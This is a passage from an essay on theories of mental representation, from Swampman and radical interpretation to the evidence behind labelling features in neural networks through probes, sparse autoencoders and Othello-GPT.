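A single cell in the frog has no parts that could match anything. But suppose the frog has a row of detectors that each respond to a different direction, arranged so that if detector A is to the left of detector B, A's direction is to the left of B's. This structure could represent where something is, but not whether it is a fly or a pellet, since both have a direction. A surgeon could test whether the frog uses the resemblance by swapping the connections of two detectors and seeing whether the frog then snaps in the wrong direction.

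Facchin notes that structural resemblance may determine how a vehicle represents its target without making the vehicle represent that target. The same map might fit many landscapes equally well, and presumably the practice of making and using the map determines which one it represents. Some philosophers believe that resemblance is enough to fix the target, while others appeal to function or information.

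Shea's theory begins with a task function, an outcome that a system reliably brings about and that selection, learning or a similar process has stabilised. Content then depends on the relation to the world that the system exploits to perform the task. This relation may be either a correlation or a structural correspondence.

If the frog's task is to get food, the correlation between the firing and food directly explains its success. The correlation with small, dark, moving things explains it only because such things are often food. So the theory seems to favour "food" as the content, and a row of detectors could add the food's direction. On this view, researchers can use recordings to find out which relations are available, but they also have to find out which outcomes made the behaviour persist. If someone raised a frog on worms and gave it one every time it snapped at a pellet, its cell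 might fire at exactly the same things as a wild frog's. But learning could have given the frog a different task, and so given the firing a different content.

### Swampman

In the frog's case, the theories differ about content even though everyone has the same recordings. Donald Davidson's 1987 Swampman thought experiment shows how content might differ even if every possible present observation were the same. In it, a random collision of particles produces an exact physical duplicate of Davidson. Nobody designed the duplicate or copied it from Davidson, and it has no ancestors. It greets Davidson's friends and discusses philosophy, and nobody notices any difference.

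On a theory that ties all functions to past selection, no part of Swampman has a function, so none of his states has content. When he looks at a red apple, his brain is in exactly the same state as Davidson's would be, but that state is neither accurate nor inaccurate. Brain scans, electrodes and conversation would give the same results for both. An investigator would therefore have excellent reason to attribute Davidson's contents to Swampman but, on this kind of theory, would be wrong. A geologist would make the same kind of mistake about the lump of settled grains with the texture of granite.

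A conceptual-role theorist, by contrast, can attribute the same contents to Swampman as to Davidson, apart from any that depend on the surroundings, because the two have the same inferential dispositions. On Fodor's theory, their contents are also the same if the causal links and their dependence on one another are the same. *The Concept of Representation in ML* reports that Shea takes a middle position, in which Swampman has no settled contents at first but acquires them by interacting with his surroundings and learning from feedback.

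Many people find it absurd that the duplicate wouldn't be thinking about anything. Dretske tried to weaken this intuition by imagining that a storm in a junkyard produced a copy of his old Toyota Tercel, identical except that the needle of its "fuel gauge" didn't move with the fuel level. He thought there was no basis for calling the gauge broken, though we are tempted to, because nobody made it to measure fuel and nothing selected it for that. Such intuitions may be habits formed in a world where anything as intricate as a gauge or an eye has a history that explains it.

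Dretske's argument is less convincing for minds than for gauges. Many philosophers believe that consciousness depends only on a person's present physical state. If they are right, Swampman has a sensation of red, and it presumably seems to him that something is red. It is hard to see how that could be so if none of his states had content. Dretske held that consciousness itself depends on content, so he could deny that Swampman has either.

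Millikan and Neander reply that intuitions can't settle the matter. Before anyone knew water's chemical composition, people would have called XYZ "water", and they would have been wrong. Millikan and Neander argue that representation may likewise turn out to be a historical kind, as species are, so we should judge theories by how well they explain actual creatures. If they are right, Swampman is not a counterexample. But we must then compare the theories on cases like the frog, about which the two disagree.

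### How a thinker tells

Thinkers also use evidence themselves to tell what is in front of them. A physicist infers that a proton has passed through a detector from instrument readings and a good deal of theory. A conceptual-role theorist may regard some of those inferences as part of what makes the physicist's thought about protons. In *Psychosemantics* (1987), Fodor objected that arguments of this kind confuse how we know something with what gives our thought its content.

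Fodor opposed meaning holism, the view that a belief's content depends on all the beliefs connected with it. If holism is true, two physicists who disagree about anything relevant to protons may never have the same thought about protons. *Staving Off Catastrophe* (Jones, Mulaire and Stich, 1991) lists holism among three threats to ordinary psychology that Fodor's book tries to answer. Fodor accepted that almost any belief can bear on whether another is true. To conclude that almost any belief can also affect another's content, we would have to assume that a belief's content consists in how we would check it, and Fodor rejected that assumption.

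In 1998, Eric Margolis drew a related distinction between what determines a concept's content and the mechanisms that sustain its connection to the world (reported in Wu 2026, *Map Users and Mapmakers*). One person might recognise gold by its colour, another by a chemical test, and a third by asking a jeweller. If content depends on a reliable connection with gold, all three can have the same concept, even though different mechanisms sustain the connection.

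A frog's lens, retina and nerves sustain the connection between the cell's firing and the world. A complete description of them would explain why both flies and pellets make the cell fire, but on Millikan's theory it wouldn't show that the firing represents food. On Neander's theory these mechanisms matter more, because content depends on what the visual system was selected to respond to. So we need a theory of content before we can say that a mechanism merely sustains a connection.

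Conceptual-role theorists can accept the distinction between evidence for content and what fixes it, yet deny that they confuse the two. Someone who never inferred "it is raining" from "it is raining and it is cold" would hardly mean by "and" what we do. At least for words like this, the claim that some inferences constitute content is a considered view. These theorists have more trouble saying which inferences constitute content and which are only ways of finding things out.

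### Whether neuroscientists observe representations

In *Neural Representations Observed*, Thomson and Piccinini (2018) argue that representations began as theoretical posits but that experimenters now routinely observe and manipulate them, just as they do neurons. On their account of sensory representation, a state represents that P if a function of the system is to produce that state so that it carries information that P and can guide behaviour with respect to P. To carry information that P, the state need only make P more probable.

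One of Thomson and Piccinini's main examples is MT, an area of the monkey's visual cortex that responds to motion. Recordings from single cells there show that most are tuned, meaning each fires most strongly for motion in a particular direction. In 1990 Daniel Salzman and colleagues used electrodes to stimulate clusters of cells tuned to the same direction, and the monkeys tended to respond as if things were moving that way. When other researchers inactivated MT with chemicals, monkeys became much worse at judging motion but no worse at other visual tasks. Thomson and Piccinini conclude that MT contains a representation of motion.

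Tuning alone would not show what a cell represents. Someone who had shown the frog only flies, for example, might have concluded that its cell was tuned to flies. *Neurophysiology practice and the complexity of sensory cortex* argues that neurophysiologists must show how far their models generalise beyond the conditions they tested. Stimulating the cells adds evidence about what they do, because it shows that their activity affects the animal's choices.

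Drayson (2025), in *Representations are (still) theoretical posits*, replies that experimenters still only infer representations. Brain scans are a poor example of observing even neural activity, because functional MRI measures changes in blood oxygen, and researchers need statistics and theoretical assumptions to interpret the images. Drayson allows that electrodes in single cells may let us observe neural activity. But not all neural activity represents something, and Thomson and Piccinini rely on criteria from a theory of representation to decide that some of it does.

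Drayson gives a similar answer to the argument from manipulation. The philosopher Ian Hacking argued that we can believe in electrons without trusting any particular theory of them, because physicists use them as tools: "if you can spray them, they are real." A neuroscientist who stimulates MT manipulates the firing of cells, but someone who denies that there are neural representations can accept this result, including the effect on the monkey. To say that the scientist has manipulated a representation, we need a theory on which the firing has content. Facchin argues similarly that, for map-like representations, looking inside the brain can reveal at most the vehicle, because representing is a relation between the vehicle and its target.

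Thomson and Piccinini could answer that all scientific observation depends on some theory. Physiologists relied on Ohm's law when they recorded the electrical signals of nerves, and nobody says they merely inferred those signals. But, as Thomson and Piccinini point out, Ohm's law was established independently of disputes about how nerves work, whereas the theory of content they rely on is one of the positions in dispute here.

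Each eye has a blind spot where the optic nerve leaves it, because the retina has no light receptors there. In monkeys, cells in the part of the visual cortex that corresponds to the blind spot still respond, apparently because the brain fills in the gap from what surrounds it. Thomson and Piccinini say that these cells represent what is happening in the region the eye can't see. The cells receive no direct signal from that region, so the attribution depends on their place in the cortical map and on a theory of what the map is for.

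Even someone who accepts Thomson and Piccinini's definition faces a further difficulty with the frog's detector. When it fires, a fly is more likely to be present, but so are food and a small, dark, moving thing, so the firing carries information about all three. The firing also guides the frog's snap, which can be useful only if food is there but is aimed at anything small, dark and moving. Electrode recordings could confirm all of this without showing whether the responses to the 30 pellets were mistakes. That depends on the detector's function, which Millikan and Neander describe differently.

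## Theories that join evidence and content

Interpretivists hold that a person believes something because the best overall interpretation of that person includes the belief. On their view, the facts that would justify an ideal interpreter in attributing the belief also make the attribution true. Someone who had all the relevant evidence and reasoned perfectly from it therefore could not miss a fact about content, as investigators of Swampman would if content depended on past selection.

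Popularity is similar. A newcomer who has been to one office party may be wrong about who is popular, but someone who knew how everyone in the office felt about a colleague, and how they would treat him in any situation, couldn't be wrong about his popularity. A rock's texture, by contrast, never guarantees its origin.

### Translation from scratch

The view grew out of a problem about language. In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. Quine imagined a linguist translating a language unrelated to any they know. A rabbit runs past and someone says "Gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit", but the word could also mean "attached rabbit parts", since those are in view whenever a rabbit is. The linguist could ask whether this is the same gavagai as that one, but would first have to translate the phrase for "the same", and different translations of that phrase could make either meaning of "gavagai"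 fit the answer.

Quine concluded that rival translations could fit everything the speakers were disposed to say, and that no fact would make one of them right. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* connects this with the idea that we have to study what people mean and believe from the outside, as someone trying to understand them would.

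Donald Davidson asked how an interpreter could discover both what a speaker believes and what the speaker's words mean. What people say depends on both, so an interpreter can explain the same remark by changing either the belief or the meaning they attribute to the speaker. Davidson's *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974) therefore excludes detailed knowledge of the speaker's beliefs and intentions from the evidence, and requires the interpreter to work out meanings and beliefs together. Gross (2012), in *Davidson, first-person authority, and the evidence for semantics*, describes the remaining evidence as which sentences the speaker holds true, or would prefer to be true, and in what circumstances.

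Davidson's principle of charity requires an interpreter to find a speaker largely rational and largely right, by the interpreter's own standards. Suppose a speaker holds a sentence true on 40 occasions. It is raining on 38 of them, and on the other two a lawn sprinkler is hitting the window. If the sentence means that it is raining, the speaker was right 38 times and made two understandable mistakes. If it means that the weather is dry, the speaker was wrong 38 times. The principle excludes the second reading, which the count alone would allow because people can have false beliefs.

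Davidson thought charity, the assumption that a subject is roughly rational, was more than a useful starting point for interpretation. According to *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation*, he held that norms of rationality always govern how we attribute beliefs, and that this is an essential feature of belief. On his view, charity is therefore constitutive, meaning that it is part of what makes something a belief. A creature that no interpreter could find even roughly rational would have no beliefs.

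Charity would supply the premise that Burge's argument from success needed, at least for beliefs. It wouldn't exclude the broad content "shadow or crack".

### Evidence in hand and all the evidence there could be

An interpreter who has observed 40 occasions can still be wrong. If the speaker holds the same sentence true the next day, when it is snowing, "something is falling from the sky" may be the better interpretation, in which case the earlier one was wrong even before it snowed.

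Davidson held that what an interpreter with all the evidence could learn about a speaker's meanings and beliefs is all there is to learn. As Gross states the thesis, the evidence available to the interpreter both determines the semantic facts and makes it possible to discover them. Davidson's reason was that meaning is "essentially public".

The public facts that matter to Davidson include a speaker's history as well as present behaviour. He denied that Swampman has thoughts, because Swampman never learned his words through contact with the things they are about. An interpreter who saw only Swampman's present behaviour would lack some of the relevant evidence.

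Daniel Dennett applied a similar approach to animals and machines. We could predict a chess program's next move by tracing the currents in the computer or studying the code, but it is usually quicker to assume that the program wants to win and knows the position, and then work out what it ought to do. Dennett called this the intentional stance, and held that anything whose behaviour we can reliably and extensively predict in this way really has beliefs and desires. A failed prediction can show that a particular attribution was wrong. If the program gives away its queen for nothing, we were wrong to say it had noticed the threat. But Dennett did not think there was a deeper fact about belief that all possible predictions might fail to reveal.

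### Solving for Karl

In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) imagined that we know all the physical facts about a man called Karl and nothing about his mind. These facts cover every particle in his body, his whole physical history, and what would have happened to him in other circumstances. The problem is to work out from them what Karl believes, what he desires and what his words mean.

Lewis denied that he was describing a real task of finding out, though his problem sounds like Davidson's with more evidence. His question was "how do the facts determine these facts?", and the all-knowing interpreter is a dispensable way of dramatising it. In Shea's terms, Lewis was asking the metaphysical question in the language of the epistemic one. He called the physical facts a data base, but their role in his theory is to fix Karl's beliefs, whether or not anybody ever uses them as evidence.

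He proposed six principles to connect the physical facts with the mental ones:

- **Charity:** Karl believes and desires what he ought to, allowing for the life he has had.
- **Rationalization:** His beliefs and desires give him good reasons for his bodily movements.
- **Truthfulness:** His attitudes to speech fit the meanings of his words, so that he wants to avoid saying "lion" when there is no lion.
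- **Generativity:** The meanings of his sentences follow from a finite and preferably simple set of rules.
- **Manifestation:** His beliefs normally show in what he is disposed to say.
- **The triangle:** His beliefs and desires are the same whether we express them in his language or in ours.

Lewis took these principles from common sense and thought that they implicitly define belief, desire and meaning. Something counts as Karl's system of beliefs, desires and meanings if and only if it more or less conforms to the principles. So charity is constitutive for Lewis too, but it doesn't require Karl to agree with us. Roughly, there should be a shared way of reasoning that would lead from our evidence to our beliefs and from Karl's evidence to his. If everybody Karl grew up with told him that whales were fish, by this principle we should attribute that mistake to him.

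Chalmers says that Davidson starts from the behavioural facts and Lewis from all the physical facts. Lewis regarded Davidson's problem as part of his own, and suspected that this part might have no definite answer by itself even if the whole problem did. Davidson's method relies heavily on what Karl says. Lewis preferred to work out Karl's attitudes first, from all his movements and the evidence he had met in his life, and then what his words mean. If no step-by-step method worked, the imaginary interpreter could test every complete interpretation. Nobody could really do that, which doesn't matter to Lewis but would matter to Davidson, who thinks that meanings are facts other people can discover.

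Lewis later decided that someone who knew everything about Karl, but nothing about other human beings, could still be wrong about what Karl believes. His *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983) gives the example of a mass-produced calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C. In a normal 58C, a certain hardware state stores a particular number in register 17. A defective 58C can be in the same state, but with different causes and effects. If we studied only the defective machine, we would have no reason to say it had stored the number. Lewis says it has, because the interpretation that works best for the whole model applies to every machine of that model. Similarly, Karl's beliefs are those that the best interpretation for his kind assigns to him.

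Interpretivists also disagree about whether content is wide. Lewis wanted to describe beliefs in a "narrowly psychological sense". In his example, Pierre has heard of a pretty city called Londres. Lewis would assign Pierre the same beliefs if the city had been Bristol and Pierre had been psychologically the same. He would presumably also assign the same beliefs to Burge's two women. Davidson's interpreter, by contrast, looks at the circumstances in which people hold sentences true, and would find shadows in one woman's world and cracks in the other's.

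### Two interpretations that fit

Karl decides each morning whether to take an umbrella, a raincoat or neither. Suppose that he thinks rain is as likely as not. If an option is worth *r* to him on a wet day and *d* on a dry day, its expected value is ½*r* + ½*d*. Another interpretation says that he puts the chance of rain at only one in four, but cares twice as much about what happens on wet days and two-thirds as much about what happens on dry ones. The expected value is then

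¼(2*r*) + ¾(⅔*d*) = ½*r* + ½*d*.

The two interpretations give every option the same value, so they predict the same choices.

If an investigator knows only Karl's choices, the evidence underdetermines Karl's beliefs. More evidence may settle the matter. If Karl has watched the weather for years and it has rained on half the days, charity favours the first interpretation, and the second was wrong all along.

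But if nothing in Karl's history, brain or speech favours either interpretation, and no principle of interpretation does, someone who believes in hidden facts about content can still say that one is correct, although nobody could ever know which. An interpretivist will say that the content is indeterminate, meaning that there is no fact about whether Karl puts the chance at one in two or one in four. As Gross explains, Davidson moves from underdetermination to indeterminacy because he thinks that the interpreter's evidence exhausts the facts, and the inference needs that premise.

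Lewis accepted some indeterminacy about the parts of sentences. Suppose a small language describes three lamps in a row, using three names and the verb "glims":

| Word | One interpretation | The other interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | The left lamp | The middle lamp |
| Bo | The middle lamp | The right lamp |
| Cy | The right lamp | The left lamp |
| glims | Is lit | Comes just after a lit lamp, going left to right and then back to the left |

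On both interpretations, "Ann glims" is true exactly when the left lamp is lit, and the other two sentences also keep their truth conditions. The first interpretation is simpler, so the preference for simple rules may favour it, but Lewis doubted that his principles could settle every such case. He also allowed for compromises when no interpretation fits perfectly, as with the confused desires of a compulsive thief.

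Lewis refused to accept that two perfect interpretations could differ about Karl's beliefs or desires, or about the truth conditions of his sentences. If someone proved that the known principles allowed this, Lewis would conclude that a principle was missing. He called this a credo, and it is hard to see what could refute it. A critic may suspect that Lewis is relying on a hidden fact after all, since he is sure there is a definite answer before he knows what would provide it. He could reply that any missing principle must also belong to our ordinary understanding of people, so it would be part of what we mean by "belief".

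Lewis nevertheless considered what to say if several schemes tied for best. We could credit Karl only with what all of them assign or, more daringly, with everything that any of them assigns. Davidson compared such choices to measuring temperature in Fahrenheit or Celsius, where different numbers record the same facts. The comparison fits the lamp example better than the umbrella example, because "rain is as likely as not" and "rain is unlikely" are sentences of our own language, and we know they differ in meaning. Gross reports that Ernest Lepore and Kirk Ludwig raise this kind of objection against Davidson.

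### The lookup table

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that would talk just like an intelligent person but think no more than a toaster. The number of conversations that people could type in an hour is enormous but finite. Programmers pick out all those in which one party's replies are sensible and store them in the machine. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. After each new remark, it finds a conversation that matches everything so far and again prints the next line.

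The machine can reply sensibly to anything, but Block says all the intelligence it shows belongs to the programmers. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Block also argues that the example extends beyond typing. If rounding sensory input finely enough makes no difference to behaviour, only finitely many sequences of input are possible in a given time, so a robot could use a table for everything it did.

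Block was attacking a behavioural account of intelligence, but his example is also a problem for any theory on which behaviour determines content. An interpreter who saw only the conversation would attribute Aunt Bertha's beliefs to the machine, perhaps including the belief that her sister lives in Leeds. In Aunt Bertha, that belief helps produce thousands of different answers, and she would change them all if she heard her sister had moved. The machine stores each answer separately, so someone could change one without changing the rest.

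Such a machine could hardly exist. Block roughly estimates that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences to choose from and 100 sentences in an hour's conversation, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that even a merely possible counterexample refutes a theory of what intelligence is. This reply is weaker against someone who only wants to explain how we attribute beliefs to the creatures we actually meet.

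Someone might instead require a thinker to avoid such an explosion of stored possibilities. Block answers that this requirement concerns internal processing, so anyone who adopts it gives up the claim that behaviour is enough. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the fault lies in the machine's linguistic behaviour and not in its internal processes. Human beings can't talk forever either, and Block says that programmers could prepare a table for any fixed length of time, so the machine's running out of stored replies after an hour may not support this argument.

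Lewis seems better able to accept Block's verdict, because his physical facts include the machine's insides. But these help only if some principle makes them relevant, and none of his six principles mentions how a thinker's internal states are organised. In the postscripts, Lewis suggests identifying attitudes with physical states that normally have the right causal role, and the table has no single state that has the causal role of Aunt Bertha's belief about her sister. An interpretivist can therefore accept Block's verdict by requiring a good interpretation to fit internal organisation too, though this means giving up the restriction to behaviour.

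### Knowing one's own mind

People usually know what they think without observing their own behaviour. Lepore and Ludwig argue that an interpreter could therefore miss a fact about what someone thinks. If two interpretations fit all of Karl's behaviour, Karl may still know which one is right.

Gross replies that how Karl knows he has a belief is a different question from what makes it true that he has it. Karl can know without evidence something that a complete interpretation would also reveal. Lepore and Ludwig would have to show that an accurate report of one's own thoughts could conflict with the best interpretation in order to refute Davidson, and Gross finds no independent argument for this in their appeal to self-knowledge. He is more worried about evidence from psycholinguistics and neuroscience, which neither an ordinary observer nor the speaker has. If a brain recording could show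 which of two rules a speaker was using, behaviour would not settle all the facts about that speaker's language.

*Meaning, Truth and Interpretation* argues that Davidson's interpreter cannot succeed at all with such limited data. Lewis can accept both criticisms because he never limited the facts to those observers or speakers can easily get.

Lewis's theory does not need an actual interpreter. Karl's beliefs depend on which interpretation best fits the physical facts and the principles, even if nobody ever works it out. The theory therefore avoids the circularity of explaining belief by reference to an interpreter who must already have beliefs. If Karl had beliefs only because somebody interpreted him, that interpreter's beliefs would require another interpreter, and so on.

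Interpretivism is harder to apply to parts of a thinker than to the whole, because charity and rationalization concern whole agents, which have reasons for what they do. A cell in the visual cortex has no reasons, and Burge's state V is not one of the woman's beliefs. We could interpret the woman as a whole and then ask how V contributes to what she believes, but several assignments of content to her visual states might fit the same beliefs. Chalmers notes that Williams (2019) combined interpretivism about thought with a theory of perception based on biological function. On a view like this, the best interpretation could determine what the woman believes about the mark in front of her, while the function of her visual system would determine what V represents.

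## The evidence used to label features in neural networks

A researcher studying an artificial neural network can read every number inside it, repeat a run exactly, and change any number to see what happens, whereas a neuroscientist can record from only a small sample of a monkey's brain cells. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, note that only the amount of computation required limits this access. Such access removes most of the doubt about what the vehicles are doing. But an exact record of a network's state does not by itself justify labeling the state "dog" rather than "animal".

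### Activations, directions and sparse autoencoders

A neural network turns its input into a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers by weights learned in training, adds up the results, and applies a simple rule such as replacing negative totals with zero. The numbers a layer produces for an input are its activations. A language model, which predicts how a text continues, has a separate list of activations at each layer for every token (a word or part of a word). In Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, each list has 2,304 numbers.

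We can picture a list of two numbers as a point on a plane, and a list of 2,304 numbers as a point in a 2,304-dimensional space. The dot product measures how far the activations extend in a given direction. If the activations are (3, 1) and the direction is (0.6, 0.8), the dot product is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. A single neuron corresponds to a direction like (1, 0), for which the dot product is just that neuron's activation. Researchers look beyond single neurons because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network can have more features than neurons because each feature has its own direction and only a few are active at once.

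A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that researchers train to find these directions. It approximates each list of activations, x, by a sum

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ.

The directions d are the same for every input. The strengths z vary with the input, and nearly all of them are zero for any one input. Training adjusts the autoencoder to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|).

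The first term of the training loss penalises inaccurate reconstruction, the second penalises using many directions at once, and λ sets the balance between them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used 73,728 directions to reconstruct Gemma's activations, which have 2,304 numbers each. Each direction is a candidate feature, but the autoencoder doesn't label it.

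### Trained probes

To look for a specific property, a researcher can train a probe, a small program that predicts the property from the network's activations. For grammar, for example, she runs a language model on sentences whose words have grammatical tags, trains the probe on some of the activations, and tests it on the rest. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations for each tag and picks the tag with the highest total. A more flexible probe is itself a small neural network.

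High accuracy shows that the probe can recover the property from the activations but, as Wu points out, not that the network's own processing uses the property. The probe may also have learned to compute the property itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, observed that if the activations preserve the whole input, a flexible enough probe with enough training can learn any task from them.

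Hewitt and Liang measured this danger by giving each word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same set of 45. "Dog" might always have tag 17, and "run" tag 3. A probe can learn these tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Using activations from the first layer of ELMo, a language model of the time, they compared probes on the real tags and the random ones:

| Probe | Correct on real tags (%) | Correct on random tags (%) | Difference |
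|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Flexible (one hidden layer) | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The flexible probe was only a tenth of a point more accurate on the real grammatical tags, but it memorised nearly all of the random ones. Its accuracy on the real tags is therefore weak evidence that the activations mark a word as a noun, because the probe might have identified the word and learned that it is usually a noun. The control also changed a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but the gap between its accuracy on real and random tags was larger on the second layer, at 31.4 points.

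*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the random-tag control task doesn't resemble real language and that a lookup table with no trained parts could solve it. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on random tags dropped substantially when the probes read a language model with random weights, so the control score depends on the activations as well as on the probe. A small gap is therefore a reason for suspicion, but its size doesn't measure exactly how much the probe contributed. Researchers still use the method, for example in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025).

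### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns to place black or white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line, and the trapped discs change colour. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) describes a language model, Othello-GPT, trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model received only lists of moves such as "C5, D6", with no rules and no board, and learned to predict a legal next move. Its first choice was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before training. A version trained without games beginning with C5 had an error rate of 0.02 per cent, so the model hadn't simply memorised games.

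Li and colleagues then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20 per cent of the time, while a nonlinear probe was wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time at the best layer. The same kind of nonlinear probe was wrong at least 25 per cent of the time on a copy of the network with random weights, so the probe alone could not account for the low error rate. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board in an essentially nonlinear way.

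To find out whether the network uses this information, the researchers altered its activations until the probe's output showed a board with one square changed, then checked the network's next predictions. If the altered board allowed ten legal moves, for example, they took the network's ten most likely moves and counted each illegal move included and each legal move missed as an error. Scored against the altered board, the network's predictions averaged 2.68 errors without the change to its activations and 0.12 with it. In another thousand cases, the altered board was one that legal play could never reach, and the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This is much better evidence than the probe's accuracy, because it measures the effect on the network's own predictions.

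The following year, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, changed the labels from black and white to "mine" (the player whose turn it was) and "theirs" (the opponent). They trained new linear probes with these labels on the network that Li and colleagues had released. The new probes were up to 99.6 per cent accurate, while linear probes for black and white reached only about 75 per cent on the same network.

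A simplified case shows why the choice of label matters so much for a linear probe. Suppose the activations contain a number m, which is 1 when a disc belongs to the player to move and −1 when it belongs to the opponent, and a number t, which is 1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is.

| Disc | Player to move | m | t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | 1 | 1 |
| Black | White | −1 | −1 |
| White | Black | −1 | 1 |
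| White | White | 1 | −1 |

A linear probe for "black" computes a score am + bt + c. The scores for the two black discs add up to 2c, and so do the scores for the two white discs, so no choice of a, b and c can give both black discs a higher score than both white ones. A flexible probe can in effect multiply m by t, which gives the colour. The 75 per cent also makes sense, because about 53 per cent of squares were empty in the positions that Li and colleagues tested. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed at random between black and white for the rest would be right about 76 per cent of the time.

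The new label, "mine" and "theirs", also fits the task. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out that the rules for a legal move depend only on which discs are yours and which are your opponent's. Nanda and colleagues found parts of the network that draw only on alternate moves, as a system tracking "mine" and "theirs" might.

Adding a single direction for the square to be flipped also changed the network's moves, with an average of 0.10 errors, not much better than the earlier 0.12. Interventions on single positions couldn't have decided between the labels, because on any given turn, changing a black disc to white is the same as changing "mine" to "theirs" or the reverse. The evidence for "mine" is that one direction per square works whichever colour is to move.

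The network's weights did not change between the two studies, so if its states represented anything about the discs in 2023, they already did in 2022, when the published label was different. The new probes changed which label the evidence supported, but they did not change any fact about the network that could determine what its states represent.

The label "mine" may still need refining. Nanda and colleagues assigned it by whether the step number was odd or even. An Othello player with no legal move has to pass, so after a pass the odd steps may belong to the other player. Researchers could therefore use games with passes to distinguish "belongs to the player whose turn it is" from "has the colour that normally moves on odd steps".

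The network also has a way of computing its moves that doesn't depend on the represented board. Late in the game, it often computed the right moves at an earlier layer than the one where the probes could recover the whole board. But changing the represented board at that stage still changed the moves, with an average of 0.112 errors.

The result holds for more than one network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and recovered the board with up to 99 per cent accuracy, using a method that needs no labelled examples.

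### Strongest examples and automated descriptions

Researchers usually label an autoencoder's features by looking at what activates them, because nobody has a list of 73,728 properties to test with probes. They run the network on a large body of text, collect the passages where a feature is most active, and ask a language model to describe what the passages have in common. To score the description, they give it to a language model along with new passages and ask which ones activate the feature. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) defines the score in a widely used set of tests as the proportion of these predictions that are correct.

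Recent papers report high scores for feature labels. In *Sparse Transformer* (October 2026), a language model described 100 randomly chosen neurons and then classified 20 new examples for each, ten on which the neuron was active and ten on which it was silent. It was right 86.6 per cent of the time for a sparse network, designed to keep most of its neurons silent, and 56.5 per cent for an ordinary network. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Making the ordinary network as wide as the sparse one raised its score only to 66.7 per cent, so sparsity accounts for most of the improvement. Korznikov and colleagues report a score of 0.90 for Gemma's autoencoder features.

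These scores depend heavily on the choice of examples. Suppose a feature is active in one passage in a thousand, and a description classifies 87 per cent of active passages and 87 per cent of silent ones correctly. In 100,000 passages, it would pick out 87 of the 100 active ones but also 12,987 silent ones, so fewer than one in a hundred of those passages would activate the feature. A test with ten active and ten silent examples would not show this, because half of its passages are active rather than one in a thousand.

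A description based on the examples that activate a feature most strongly may not fit its weaker activity. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports much lower scores for randomly chosen passages than for a mixture that included the strongest examples.

Randomly chosen passages that don't activate a feature do little to distinguish between similar labels for it. If a feature responds to dogs, and these passages are about tax law and football, the labels "dogs" and "animals" will score equally well. A passage about horses would distinguish them, but the test may not include one.

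### Good labels for a random network

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the whole procedure to networks that had learned nothing. They used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. For each model, they trained autoencoders on the normal network and on several versions with random weights, including the model before training. As a control, they replaced the numbers that encode each token in the trained network with new random noise at every occurrence, so that even repeated tokens had different encodings.

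A language model described 100 features sampled from each autoencoder. It then used each description to judge whether the marked tokens in a passage activate the feature. For the largest network, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between the trained and random versions was wider for smaller networks.

The examples in the paper help explain how a random network can do so well. One feature from an untrained network was most active on the word "trainers". Its automated description began "Nouns denoting people who train others", but its three strongest examples were about staff at a tennis club, devices for practising medical tasks, and Asics shoes. A random network does the same thing to a word each time it appears, so an autoencoder can easily find a direction for that word. A test passage containing "trainers" would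 count in favour of the description, whichever kind of trainer it was about.

Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread increased from layer to layer in the trained networks, as expected if later features respond to more abstract properties, but stayed low in the random networks. They therefore don't deny that autoencoders find learned features in trained networks, but their result shows that a high average score isn't enough to establish that a feature was learned. The score may accurately measure how well a label predicts when a feature is active, and still give no reason to prefer the label "people who train others" to "the word 'trainers'".

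Korznikov and colleagues questioned whether an autoencoder finds the directions that the network itself uses. They made artificial activations by adding up a few directions at a time from a known set of 3,200, and tested whether autoencoders could recover the set. When some directions were much more common than others, as they seem to be in real networks, three of the four types of autoencoder recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of them, and the fourth recovered 43 per cent. Yet all four reproduced about 71 per cent of the variation in the activations, so good reconstruction is poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the right directions.

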